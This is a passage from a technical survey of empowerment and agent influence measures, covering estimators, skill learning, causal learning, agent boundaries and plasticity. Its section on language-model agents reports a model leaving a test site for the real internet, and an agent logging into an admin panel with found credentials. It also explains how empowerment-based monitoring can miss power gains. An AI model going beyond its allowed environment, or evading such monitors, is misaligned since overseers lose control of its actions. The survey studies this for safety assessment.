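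We can check this on the k = 0.8 lamp, with an agent that uses each switch position half the time. H(A) is 1 bit. Suppose the decoder gives probability c to "on" when the lamp is lit and to "off" when it is dark. This guess is right nine times in ten, so the bound is

1 + 0.9 log₂ c + 0.1 log₂(1 − c).

| Decoder's confidence, c | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 70% | 0.363 bits |
| 90% | 0.531 bits |
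| 99% | 0.323 bits |
| 99.99% | −0.329 bits |

The bound equals the true value of 0.531 bits when the decoder's confidence matches its accuracy. An overconfident decoder that makes the same guesses gives a smaller bound, which can be negative. A negative bound is still correct but uninformative, since information is never below zero.

Good guesses alone aren't enough either. If the agent always leaves the switch on, a decoder that always guesses "on" is never wrong, but H(A) is 0 and so is the bound. Belikov separates these two sources of error:

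bound ≤ information the current policy sends ≤ empowerment.

A better decoder closes the gap on the left, but the agent needs a better policy to close the one on the right. For the worn fan switch, a perfect decoder gives 0.311 bits if the agent chooses uniformly, and the agent must change its policy to reach 0.322 bits.

Belikov also explains why the action is usually easier to predict than the result. In a grid, only one move leads from a given square to a given neighbour, but the agent might go to any of four neighbours. A simple model that predicts a single average position would place the agent between those neighbours.

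The guarantee holds for the average over all possible trials, not for the particular trials used in training. Suppose a camera photographs a lamp with a dummy switch, and image noise makes every photograph unique. A large decoder could memorise the switch position for each photograph, and the estimated influence would then be 1 bit, although the true value is 0. The decoder would do no better than chance on new photographs. An assessor therefore has to test the decoder on trials it hasn't seen.

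### From learned models to learned skills

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, still worked forwards. Their agent learned a model of its environment from the transitions it had experienced, using Gaussian process regression, which also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They estimated empowerment by sampling from this model instead of summing over all states. The agent used empowerment to choose where to explore next, so it could find the goal without trying everything.

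Mohamed and Rezende applied Barber and Agakov's bound to sequences of five actions. Their decoder takes the first and last images and reconstructs the sequence one action at a time. A second network proposes sequences and learns to favour those the decoder can reconstruct. In a small two-room environment, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values but an R² of 0.90, which suggests that they ranked the squares almost perfectly but gave less accurate values in bits. In a maze filling with lava, an agent that followed the estimates built a wall to stop the flow.

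These action sequences were open-loop, so the agent could not correct its course along the way. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) used closed-loop policies, which allow such corrections, and had the decoder infer which policy the agent had followed. In a noisy 25×25 grid with four rooms, an open-loop agent could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 different states (2.2 bits), while a closed-loop agent could reach 45.9 (5.5 bits).

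Their first algorithm explored poorly. With 30 equally likely policies, the agent's reward was log₂ 30 + log₂ q, where q is the probability that the decoder gave to the right policy. In a familiar place where the decoder was certain and correct, the reward was 4.9 bits. In a new place, the untrained decoder might give the right policy a probability of only 1%, for a reward of −1.7 bits. The agent would therefore learn to avoid new places that might have given it more options.

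A second algorithm, which inferred individual actions from the final observation, was easier to train with neural networks. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) showed that this algorithm's reward is biased in environments with randomness, so the algorithm can settle on policies that don't maximize empowerment.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, objected that variational bounds need many samples, are often unstable in training, and may be biased. Their method, LatentGCE, learns to represent states and action sequences as lists of numbers, in such a way that

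later state ≈ G × action sequence + Gaussian noise,

where G is a matrix that depends on the starting state. The capacity of this kind of channel has a known formula, so the method needs no decoder. It balanced a simulated inverted pendulum using only images. However, the formula gives the capacity of the learned model, which can be higher or lower than that of the environment. If the model exaggerates what the actions do, the estimate will be too high.

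### How SEE turns skills into an estimate

Many later methods learn skills that lead to distinguishable results. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues point out that this optimises only effective empowerment. It teaches the agent to make better use of its current situation but not to reach a better one. Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), an algorithm from *Scaling Empowered Agents*, adds a second policy to lead the agent to better situations.

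The skill policy chooses actions based on the current state, the state where the skill began, and a label z. The label is a random point on a sphere, or on a circle in the simplest environments. A classifier then looks at the starting state and a later state and tries to pick out the true label from a batch of random ones. Methods that learn by comparing true and false matches in this way are called contrastive. The classifier gives each label the score

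f(s₀, s₊, z) = z · (φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)) / τ,

where φ is a neural network that turns a state into a list of numbers and τ is fixed at 0.1. The score is high if the change of state, as represented by φ, points in the direction of z.

The skill policy's reward compares the true label with the average:

r = log₂ [ e^f(true label) / average of e^f over all candidates ].

Suppose there are four candidates, and e^f is 5 for the true label and 1 for each of the others. The average is 2, so the reward is log₂(5/2) = 1.32 bits. With four candidates, the reward can't exceed log₂ 4 = 2 bits, however large e^f is for the true label. SEE uses 1,024 candidates, which limits its estimates to 10 bits.

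A value function, the standard tool for predicting future reward, adds up these rewards over time:

V(s₀, z) = (1 − γ) E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ].

Suppose an ant's skills are indistinguishable for 100 steps and worth 3 bits per step after that. With γ = 0.99, the value is 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 3 ≈ 1.1 bits. By Barber and Agakov's argument, the average value over all skills is a lower bound on effective empowerment, and therefore on potential empowerment.

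The second policy learns to reach states where this average is high. Its reward in each state is the average value of eight random skills that start there. In each training episode, the agent follows the second policy for 100 steps, then picks a skill at random and follows it for the rest of the episode. As the second policy improves, these episodes train the skills in the states it reaches, which improves the estimates for those states.

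The full reward discourages exploration early in training, so SEE leaves out the average over candidates for the first 30% of training and phases it in over the next 50%. The value function isn't a lower bound until the average is fully phased in.

Ji and colleagues prove that, with a perfect classifier and exact updates, further training never reduces the information that the skills send. They acknowledge that these conditions don't hold with neural networks, so the evidence that SEE works comes from experiments.

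### What SEE learned to do

They tested the algorithm in simulated environments where the agent received no external reward:

| Environment | What the classifier sees | Where the second policy goes | What the skills then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in an arena with a ball | All 42 features of the state | The middle of the arena | Walk in different directions |
| Same arena | Position of the ball | The ball | Kick the ball in different directions |
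| Gripper with three cubes | Positions of the cubes | Behind the cubes | Knock the cubes in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter | The agent's inventory | Toward materials and tools | Mine, build and make more tools |

Restricting the classifier in this way doesn't restrict the agent, which still uses the full observation to choose its actions.

In Craftax-Classic, the observation has 1,345 numbers and there are 17 possible actions. The result mentioned above, 7 to 8 of 22 achievements against about 5.5 for the best previous method, came after a billion steps. That count omits the extra simulation SEE used to train its classifier, which required a simulator that could copy states. The extra simulation added 0.9 steps for every counted step, so part of the improvement might come from additional experience.

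Some of the agent's behaviour resembled what earlier researchers had predicted from empowerment. Early in training, it surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables when enemies attacked. It also learned to dodge and kill enemies. An agent rewarded only for survival learned to survive but not to craft anything complicated.

Ji and colleagues compared SEE with LatentGCE and Mohamed and Rezende's method in the ant and cube environments. Neither alternative moved the ant to the middle of the arena or reliably kept the agent near the ball or the cubes. However, the researchers had to write much of the code for both alternatives because no complete public version existed, so better-tuned versions might do better.

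They also removed parts of SEE to test which ones mattered. When the skills always began at the start of an episode, the second policy ended up far from the middle of the arena and from the cubes. The skills had learned nothing about the places that the second policy needed to evaluate.

Replacing the simple scoring formula with a more flexible network made behaviour worse. The ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 under the original formula. In the ant environment, the flexible network gave higher empowerment estimates even though the ant explored less. A similar problem arose when the classifier for the ant trained only on the exact states where skills began. It learned to recognise tiny movements, so the estimate rose while the ant barely moved. In Craftax-Classic, by contrast, training on exact starting states worked best.

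SEE adds random noise to the classifier's input states in the ant and cube environments to keep the classifier from relying on such tiny movements. Without noise, even tiny movements can give unlimited empowerment in a continuous world.

When Ji and colleagues left the average over candidates out of the reward throughout training, the Craftax-Classic agent unlocked more than nine achievements, the most of any version, but its value function no longer estimated empowerment. When they included the average from the beginning, the agent unlocked far fewer. The achievements are therefore good evidence that SEE learns useful behaviour, but weaker evidence that its estimates are accurate or that empowerment itself is responsible for that behaviour.

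### Empowerment as preparation for a task

If empowerment helps with many goals, an agent might learn a specific task faster after first learning to seek empowerment. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* tested this in a grid small enough to calculate empowerment without a learned estimator. To avoid choosing a single horizon, the researchers added up the empowerment for every horizon, multiplying the weight by 0.95 for each extra step.

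They then trained the agents to reach particular squares. With REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm, agents that had first learned to seek empowerment needed less data than agents that started from scratch, even when moves sometimes went astray. There was no clear benefit with PPO, a more advanced algorithm, perhaps because it already reduces the random variation in learning that empowerment seems to help with. Learning to seek empowerment first can therefore be useful when its values are known, but it is still unclear whether the benefit would survive an estimator's errors in a large environment.

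### Estimates for language model agents

Power is also hard to estimate from text because many sentences can describe the same state. An estimator that counts outcomes would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different results. Song and colleagues therefore use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Their method, EELMA, trains one contrastive classifier to match a later observation with the current observation, and another to match it with both the current observation and the action. The estimate is the average difference between the two classifiers' scores, which measures how much knowing the action helps to match the later observation.

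In text versions of a grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where effective empowerment could also be calculated directly, EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values. When the same states appeared in varied wording, EELMA's typical error was 0.048 bits in the grid and 0.127 bits in the puzzle, compared with 0.302 and 0.438 bits for counting.

Effective empowerment depended strongly on the agent's setup. Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting reduced it from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. These experiments used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current ones, so the results are more informative about the method than about current agents' abilities.

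In WebArena, a test of web browsing, estimated empowerment rose with task performance in three of four domains, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping domain showed no such relationship. Song and colleagues suggest that the difficulty there lay in reasoning about prices, not in navigating the site. Across all domains, the correlation was only 0.39.

Some high estimates were misleading. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts at the Reddit tasks. This gave it a variety of new pages to visit and a fairly high score, but it did badly at the tasks. In τ-bench, a test of customer service with software tools, three sizes of Qwen2.5 had the following estimates in the airline domain:

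| Model size | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 0.71 |
| 32 billion | 0.74 |

Performance followed the same order, although three models would match by chance one time in six. In the retail domain, the estimates came in the reverse order. The smaller models invented invalid tool calls that produced many different error messages, and EELMA counted these as influence.

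A final experiment tested whether the estimates could show when an agent gains access to something important. The agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and use them to log in to a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember the previous step, but failed when it could not. The average estimate was 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. The site gave no reward for logging in, so the estimate identified an important action without anyone having to specify it in advance.

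This kind of monitoring would work less well on a more reliable agent. The score compares the results of an action with the results of the agent's usual behaviour in the same state. When the estimate is exact, an action the agent takes with probability p can score at most log₂(1/p) bits. An action it takes 75% of the time can therefore score at most 0.415 bits. As with the predictable agents discussed earlier, an action it always takes scores 0, however much access the action provides.

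The negative scores show another limitation, since true effective empowerment is never negative. EELMA's estimate is the difference between two classifiers' lower bounds, and that difference can be too high or too low. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing similar agents, but they can't guarantee that an agent has at least a certain amount of influence.

### When does a low estimate show low power?

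An estimate may be low because the agent hasn't explored enough. Suppose a door has a lock with 10,000 possible codes, one of which opens it. An agent that knows the code can choose whether the door opens, so it has 1 bit of power. An agent that tries 1,000 codes at random has a 90% chance of never finding the right one. If it doesn't find it, every code it tried had the same result, so even a perfect decoder would give an estimate of 0 bits. More data of the same kind would help only if it included the right code.

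In the login experiment, GPT-4o never logged in without memory, but it gained access to the administration panel when it could remember a single step. This matters for safety because an assessor who had only the attempts without memory would have had no record of what the model could do. Effective empowerment can rise quickly when someone gives an agent a better prompt, a new tool or more time to learn.

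A loose bound can also make the estimate too low. The agent may already have useful skills that the decoder fails to recognise, or the method may have a ceiling, like the 10 bits in SEE. Assessors can check for this by training a larger decoder on the same data or using more candidates. If the estimate rises on new trials, the earlier bound was loose. If it stays the same, this is some evidence that the decoder has found most of the information in the data, but it doesn't rule out influence through actions the agent never tried.

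A decoder that picks up trivial differences can overestimate an agent's useful power. If the decoder has memorised noise, testing it on new trials will expose the error. If an ant really can control tiny movements of its legs, new trials will confirm it, but this is little evidence that the ant can do anything useful. Adding noise or restricting the output can remove these differences, but may also hide important ones. For example, a classifier given only the positions of three cubes would miss a gripper's ability to press an emergency stop button.

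A low estimate is therefore weak evidence of low power if the agent has explored too little or the bound may be loose. A high lower bound computed on new trials is much stronger evidence that the agent can influence the chosen outputs. Showing that an agent has little power requires an upper bound, which requires knowing what would happen under every action the agent could carry out. For the locked door, that means trying all 10,000 codes or examining the lock.

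## Does learning causal structure give an agent more power?

Learning how something works can make it easier to control. For example, someone who takes a combination lock apart may find the code without trying all 10,000 combinations. In *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* (2024), the developmental psychologist Gopnik claims that an agent that learns an accurate causal model will "necessarily" increase its empowerment. She also claims that increasing empowerment leads to a more accurate causal model, though perhaps only an implicit one.

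Her argument starts from the interventionist view of causation, which holds that X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y. Testing for a cause therefore means looking for high mutual information between interventions and outcomes. An agent seeking control looks for relations similar to those a scientist looks for when seeking causes.

Gopnik distinguishes two ways to gain empowerment. An agent can do science, changing its beliefs to match the world by finding out what already affects what, or engineering, changing the world to match its ideas. For example, a designer who connects a pedal to a car's engine creates a new causal relation.

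Yiu, Allen and colleagues, including Gopnik, acknowledge some gaps in this argument in a later paper, *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025). Real actions aren't always ideal interventions, which must come from outside the system and affect the outcome only through the chosen variable. The formal theories also don't fit together. Standard causal theory treats an experiment as coming from outside the learner's model, but in practice a scientist uses the model to choose which experiment to run. Yiu and colleagues write that a formal bridge would be "very desirable", so the "necessarily" in the argument hasn't yet been proved.

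### What does an agent gain by understanding?

The answer depends on which actions count as available. Suppose an agent gets one attempt at the lock. If the modeler allows every code and uses the true transition rule, the agent's empowerment over the door is 1 bit both before and after it learns the code, because the right code was always among its possible actions. But learning the code raises its effective empowerment from about 0.0015 bits, when it picks codes at random, to 1 bit.

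If the modeler counts only what the agent can do on purpose, learning the code raises empowerment itself from 0 bits to 1. As with the lamp whose wiring the agent couldn't see, "open the door" becomes an available action only once the agent knows the code. Gopnik's claim is most plausible when empowerment is counted this way.

An agent's estimate of its own empowerment can fall as its model improves, for example when it discovers that a switch it thought worked has no effect.

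Some causal knowledge concerns things the agent can't affect. Gopnik says the moon causes the tides because moving it would change them, even if nobody can move it. This is enough for causation on the interventionist view, but empowerment covers only actions the agent can take. A sailor who understands the tides can choose a better time to leave the harbour, and so gains some control over the boat. A tide table would help the sailor just as much, even if the sailor didn't know what causes the tides.

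An agent can also gain control without an explicit model. Yiu and colleagues note that model-free reinforcement learning needs no internal model of the environment. An agent could control a lamp with two learned habits, one that turns it on and one that turns it off. The agent could even gain power without learning anything, for example if an electrician repaired an unreliable switch.

A model is more useful when goals change, because the agent can use it to work out actions it has never practised. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work linking sufficiently general goal-directed behaviour to an implicit world model, under formal assumptions about the goals and environments. An agent with a few fixed habits may not meet those assumptions.

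### Does seeking control lead to understanding?

An agent that maximises empowerment learns about only some causes. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) studies agents that learn skills together with a decoder, which guesses the skill from the starting state and a later one. The paper proves that a perfect decoder that keeps only the information it needs will represent two starting states identically if the agent can produce the same outcomes from both. For example, it ignores the colour of a maze's walls. It also treats two versions of a game as the same if they differ only in which button makes the character jump and which makes it crouch. The result is a model of only what the agent can influence.

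Seeking control can also stop an agent from learning. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested agents in a grid with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded for one-step empowerment stayed where it started. It never died, but it discovered almost nothing. An agent rewarded for information gain, which measures how much an observation improves its model, explored most thoroughly but often slid from the ice into the lava. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and died less often for each new state it found.

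Gopnik could reply that her claim is about gaining empowerment, while this agent only sought places where its estimated empowerment was already high. Salge and colleagues had suggested that uncertainty in an agent's model acts like noise and lowers its estimate of its empowerment, so an agent that could predict how exploring would improve its model might explore to maximise that estimate. The agents in the grid made no such predictions.

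Curiosity-based objectives also did best overall in larger experiments by Keller and colleagues, who trained agents with 24 objectives that need no external reward and tested how useful the resulting world models were for later tasks. In Craftax-Classic, many objectives from the family that includes empowerment and skill learning did no better than random exploration. Keller and colleagues suspect that the usual estimators of mutual information work poorly on images, so these results are stronger evidence against current methods than against Gopnik's idea.

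### Children, adults and star machines

Gopnik's evidence comes mainly from children. In experiments from the 1970s, researchers connected a baby's foot to a mobile with a ribbon, so that kicking moved the mobile. Three-month-olds varied their kicks and watched the results. In similar studies, babies continued to act even when they barely looked at what they had caused, and they smiled when an effect depended on their actions but not when it happened regardless of what they did. Two-year-olds who saw a hand push a toy car into a block and light a lamp could then make the lamp light the same way. If the car moved by itself, they learned to expect the light but didn't try to produce it.

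Yiu and colleagues tested older children and adults with three machines that turned one star into another. Each machine had three slots of different sizes. One always produced the same size of star, one produced random sizes, and one produced larger stars from larger slots. If people use the slots equally often and the random sizes are equally likely, the earlier formula for empowerment gives:

| Machine | Variety of sizes | Uncertainty once the slot is known | Empowerment over size |
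|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same size | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Random size | 1.585 bits | 1.585 bits | 0 bits |
| Size follows the slot | 1.585 bits | 0 bits | 1.585 bits |

The paper calls the constant machine "controllable" because its output is reliable, although the choice of slot makes no difference to it.

The participants, 120 adults and 80 children aged five to ten, watched a narrator use each slot three times, and all the results stayed on the screen. The researchers then added an extra small slot to every machine and asked participants to make new things: an extra small star, hats of three sizes, and light bulbs that varied in brightness.

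| Task | Children correct | Adults correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small star | 46% | 81% | 33% |
| Nine hats of different sizes | 56% | 87% | 22% |
| Bright bulb, when the constant machine made medium stars | 58% | 70% | 8% |
| Dim bulb | 48% | 69% | 17% |

When asked which machine they would keep for work, to make new things, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the one whose output depended on the slot. For play, the figures fell to 31% and 59%, and the children's choices were spread almost evenly across the three machines. This is some evidence against the idea that children seek empowerment for its own sake, since one would expect that preference to show most clearly in play.

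A second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines. In one, the choice of slot determined the star's size, while its brightness was random. In the other, the reverse was true. This time participants dropped 18 stars into the slots themselves. When asked for an extra large star, 46% of children and 63% of adults chose the right slot, compared with 12.5% by chance. For an extra bright star, the figures were 42% and 70%. Both machines offer the same empowerment over the star as a whole, so participants had to work out which feature they could control.

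These results are good evidence that people can use a few examples to learn which actions control which features, and then apply this knowledge to new goals. They don't show that people learned this because they wanted empowerment. In the first study participants only watched, and in both studies the researchers set the goals. To test Gopnik's claim more directly, researchers could let people explore freely and check whether those who sought more control ended up with better causal models.

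### Exploring with a causal mask

Two methods from 2025 try to build this mutual support into learning algorithms. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, call theirs Empowerment through Causal Learning (ECL). It has three stages:

1. The agent collects data and trains a "dense" model, which predicts each part of the next state from every state variable and action. It then learns a causal mask, a table of zeros and ones that marks which of these inputs each prediction needs. For a lamp, the mask should keep the switch and drop the colour of the wallpaper.
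2. The agent explores with a policy meant to increase empowerment under the mask, and uses the new data to correct the mask.
3. The agent learns a task by planning with the masked model. It receives a curiosity bonus where the masked model predicts worse than the dense one.

The second stage is supposed to maximise the difference between empowerment in the masked model and in the dense one. To simplify the calculation, Cao and colleagues drop two entropy terms and maximise only

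E_π [ D_KL( p_mask(s'|s,a) ‖ p_dense(s'|s,a) ) ],

which measures how much the two models disagree. This can differ greatly from empowerment. If both models correctly describe a lamp that always obeys its switch, the quantity is 0, although empowerment is 1 bit. If no action makes any difference but the models disagree about what will happen, the quantity is positive and empowerment is 0. The policy may therefore be useful mainly because it finds places where the mask might be wrong.

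Cao and colleagues tested ECL on simulated objects whose colours affect one another, objects that push each other around a grid, a robot arm, and three sets of tasks that use images. They compared it with four causal methods and two dense models. Two of the causal methods, CDL and REG, learn masks in ways that ECL can also use, so the researchers could compare the resulting graphs of causes and effects. The F1 score below penalises both missing and false links, and a perfect graph scores 1:

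| Causal graph | CDL | ECL with a CDL-style mask | REG | ECL with a REG-style mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Several causes of one effect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Densely connected | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

This is some evidence that ECL's exploration improves the causal model, although another causal method, GRADER, scored 0.98 on the densely connected graph. The version of ECL with a CDL-style mask also earned the highest reward in the three main environments and often learned with less data.

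It is harder to tell whether the causal mask produced the extra reward, because Cao and colleagues didn't test ECL with only the mask removed. They did try merging the first stage with task learning, removing the curiosity bonus and changing the exploration objective. The dense models lacked the mask, but they also lacked ECL's exploration and curiosity bonus. Without the bonus, ECL earned about as much reward as CDL, which suggests that curiosity accounts for much of ECL's advantage over CDL.

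### Weighting actions by their effect on reward

*Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses causal structure to create extra training data without further interaction. Its method, CIP, estimates which state variables affect the reward, then swaps the values of variables that seem irrelevant between recorded experiences. For example, if the position of a cup doesn't matter for kicking a ball, the agent can reuse a recorded kick with the cup somewhere else.

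CIP next estimates how strongly each part of an action, such as the movement of one joint, affects the reward. These estimates become weights in a bonus for the policy:

bonus = weighted H(A|s) − weighted H(A|s,s').

This is the mutual information between the action and the next state, except that the weights make control over something that never affects the reward count for little. A robot would get almost no credit for being able to switch a lamp on and off if its task were to kick a ball. Unlike empowerment, CIP therefore favours influence that helps with one task.

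The main tests covered 36 tasks, including 17 with a robot arm, 15 in which simulated bodies move around, and one in which a robotic hand opens a door. The baselines were SAC, a standard algorithm that rewards varied actions, and two newer algorithms, BAC and ACE. CIP opened the door almost every time after 700,000 steps, while the others made little progress. Cao and colleagues also removed the extra data and the bonus in turn. Average returns on four of the movement tasks were:

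| Task | CIP | Without extra data | Without the bonus | SAC | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,418 | 6,231 | 6,295 | 6,062 | 5,922 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,594 | 12,225 | 10,986 | 10,888 | 9,390 |
| Walker2d | 5,624 | 5,294 | 5,547 | 5,251 | 4,922 |
| Hopper Stand | 936 | 931 | 785 | 936 | 912 |

The bonus clearly helps in some tasks, but the researchers removed the mutual information and the causal weights together, and didn't test a version that kept the mutual information and weighted every part of the action equally. ACE allows an indirect comparison because it uses causal weights to reward varied actions without the second term of CIP's bonus. It did worse than SAC in five of the eight movement tasks for which the paper lists returns, so causal weights don't seem to help reliably by themselves, although the two algorithms may differ in other ways. In three other tasks, CIP did worse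 when the researchers replaced its method of finding causes with either of two alternatives. This suggests that the choice of weights matters, but not that the weights help because they are causal.

Opening the door reliably gives an agent more control over one outcome. The other returns and success rates also show how well agents perform the tasks they trained on, and the learning curves show how much data they needed. Neither paper measured how many different outcomes the trained agents could bring about. To test whether causal structure increases that kind of power, researchers could train otherwise identical agents with a correct causal graph, a scrambled graph with the same number of links, and no graph, then compare how much information each agent's skills send to later states.

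## Do the answers depend on where the agent's boundary is drawn?

Every measure so far starts from an agent whose actions and observations somebody has already picked out. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can avoid this step. On their view, whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of choices that an observer makes before measuring anything. Each of their four conditions for agency requires one choice:

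| Condition | What the observer chooses | A case with two possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| A boundary | What belongs to the system | A person holding a stick, with or without the stick |
| Being the source of its actions | Which causal variables to consider | A wall that "falls over" when a wrecking ball hits it |
| A goal | Which goals are meaningful | A rock that "wants" to roll downhill |
| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs |

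### Are these choices arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but they mention that an observer could follow Dennett and pick the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does. They leave this idea for later work, but we can try it on each condition in turn.

Testing by prediction works fairly well for goals. It rules out constant rewards, which fit any behaviour and so can't be used to predict any. Giving a rock the goal "roll downhill" adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity, but giving a working thermostat the goal "keep the room at 20°" helps us predict what it will do when someone opens a window. Prediction doesn't always identify a single goal, though. The grid policy, for example, seemed to pursue a narrower goal than its real one.

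The best choice of causal variables depends on what someone wants to predict. A model that leaves out the ice under the mouse can't show how the mouse will behave after the floor changes. But predictive usefulness isn't always enough to choose between models, because two models can make the same predictions while only one of them contains an agent. This is true of the models of the mouse and its cheese with and without mechanism variables.

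How much an agent adapts depends on the time scale. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Hadi's write-up of a talk from March 2026, reports how Abel applied this to language models. A model may respond strongly to its input within one context window, but it doesn't adapt at all over months if its weights don't change. The short time scale matters to someone writing a prompt, and the long one matters to someone waiting for the model to learn from its mistakes.

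"Arbitrary" therefore seems too strong. Once people specify what they want to predict and what might change, they can rule out many frames. Agency is then more like speed, which depends on what it is measured against but isn't a matter of taste. However, physics has a rule for converting speeds between frames, and no such rule exists yet for agency. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither defined reference frames mathematically nor proved their claim formally.

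### One learner, two descriptions

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) develops some of the mathematics of the boundary. It considers a program that plays video games and shrinks each screen image before its neural network processes it. We can count the shrinking as part of the agent or the environment. The program behaves the same either way, but the optimal value function, which gives the most reward an agent can expect from each state, is generally different.

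In Jiang's smallest example, situations A and B are equally common. Only one action is available, and it earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell the situations apart, so it predicts 0.5 every time.

| Where A and B become indistinguishable | True expected reward | Learner's prediction | Standard guarantee on average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 | At least −0.5 |
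| In the environment | 0.5 | 0.5 | At least 0.5 |

The learner earns 0.5 on average in both rows. In the top row, the standard analysis treats the learner's prediction as wrong by 0.5 in each situation and subtracts 2√0.25 = 1 from the guarantee. Rewards can't be negative here, so the guarantee is useless.

The learner's own data can't show which description is right, because both produce the same data. Jiang solves this with an analysis that refers to states only through the learner's predictions, averaged over situations that would naturally arise. The analysis guarantees 0.5 wherever one puts the boundary. This suggests that one way to deal with frame-dependence is to look for quantities that stay the same when the boundary moves.

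### Where does a faulty motor belong?

Suppose a controller orders a robot to go left or right, and a faulty motor reverses the order one time in ten. The robot's action is the order if the motor counts as part of the world, but the movement if the motor counts as part of the robot.

| | Motor in the world | Motor in the robot |
|---|---|---|
| What the action is | The order | The movement |
| Chance of ending up on the left under do(left) | 90% | 100% |
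| Empowerment over the robot's position | 0.531 bits | 1 bit |
| Chance of reaching a side the robot is aiming for | 90% | 90% |

If the motor counts as part of the robot, do(left) sets the wheels' movement directly and bypasses the fault. Empowerment rises to 1 bit because the final position shows exactly how the robot moved, and the controller can make both movements equally likely. But the fault remains, and a robot that tries to go left still fails one time in ten.

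The last row gives the robot's capability for each goal, and it doesn't depend on the boundary. This holds only if the modeler allows the same physical possibilities in both cases. A modeler who counted the motor as part of the robot and then allowed the policy "always move left" would credit the robot with something it can't do.

Sutton and Barto's convention counts the motor as part of the environment, since the controller can't set the movement at will. This suits a programmer writing the controller. A person standing next to the robot may prefer to count the motor as part of the agent, because the movement could hurt them whatever the controller ordered. The best boundary may also change over time. Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow. After a repair, for example,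 "move left" would become an action the controller can choose.

### Influence in the other direction

Information also crosses the boundary inward, from the world to the agent. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues measure this with the directed information from observations to actions:

P(λ, ℰ) = max_{e∈ℰ} I(O_{a:b} → A_{c:d}).

Here λ is the agent and ℰ is a set of possible environments. The observations come from steps a to b and the actions from steps c to d. If ℰ contains only one environment, plasticity is how much the agent's observations influence its actions.

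An agent has zero plasticity if it always does the same thing, follows a fixed schedule or acts at random. A deterministic agent can have high plasticity, although its effective empowerment is always zero. For example, an agent that presses a button exactly when a random light comes on has 1 bit of plasticity per step.

The definition covers only behaviour, so beliefs that never affect an action don't count. Abel and colleagues suggest that the same approach could measure how observations influence an agent's memory, parameters or policy.

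In two small experiments from Abel's talk, learners chose between two slot machines. As one learner made more of its choices at random, its plasticity fell, reaching zero when every choice was random. Learners that started with optimistic estimates of the payouts had more empowerment than pessimistic ones, which tended to stick to one machine.

### The mirror and the limit on the sum

Abel and colleagues define an environment in the same way as an agent, except that it produces observations instead of actions. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns one definition into the other. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. When Alice plays poker against Bob, her influence on his play is the same quantity as his responsiveness to hers.

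The mirror relation between plasticity and empowerment follows almost immediately from their definitions. In the abstract of the published version, Abel and colleagues explain that both use the same measure, with the direction of influence reversed. This means that no agent can have any empowerment in an environment that ignores its actions.

The conservation law for directed information also extends to arbitrary periods. Effective empowerment and plasticity add up to all the information that the actions and observations share, given what happened before:

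E + P = I(A_{a:b}; O_{c:d} | A_{1:a−1}, O_{1:c−1}).

Here E runs from the actions to the observations and P runs back over the same two periods. Two sequences can't share more information than either of them can hold, so

E + P ≤ min(n_A log₂|A|, n_O log₂|O|),

where n_A and n_O are the numbers of actions and observations in the two periods, and |A| and |O| are the numbers of options for each.

The preprint calculates the lengths of the periods as b − a and d − c, which is one step too short because the periods include both endpoints. Suppose that, in a single step, an agent sets a working switch by tossing a coin and then sees the lamp. Its empowerment is 1 bit and its plasticity is 0, so the sum is 1 bit. But all four endpoints are 1, so both calculated lengths are 0, and the printed limit would be 0 bits. Adding 1 to each length gives the correct limit of 1 bit. The length without the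 added 1 is right for plasticity alone when the agent acts first, because no observation can influence the first action.

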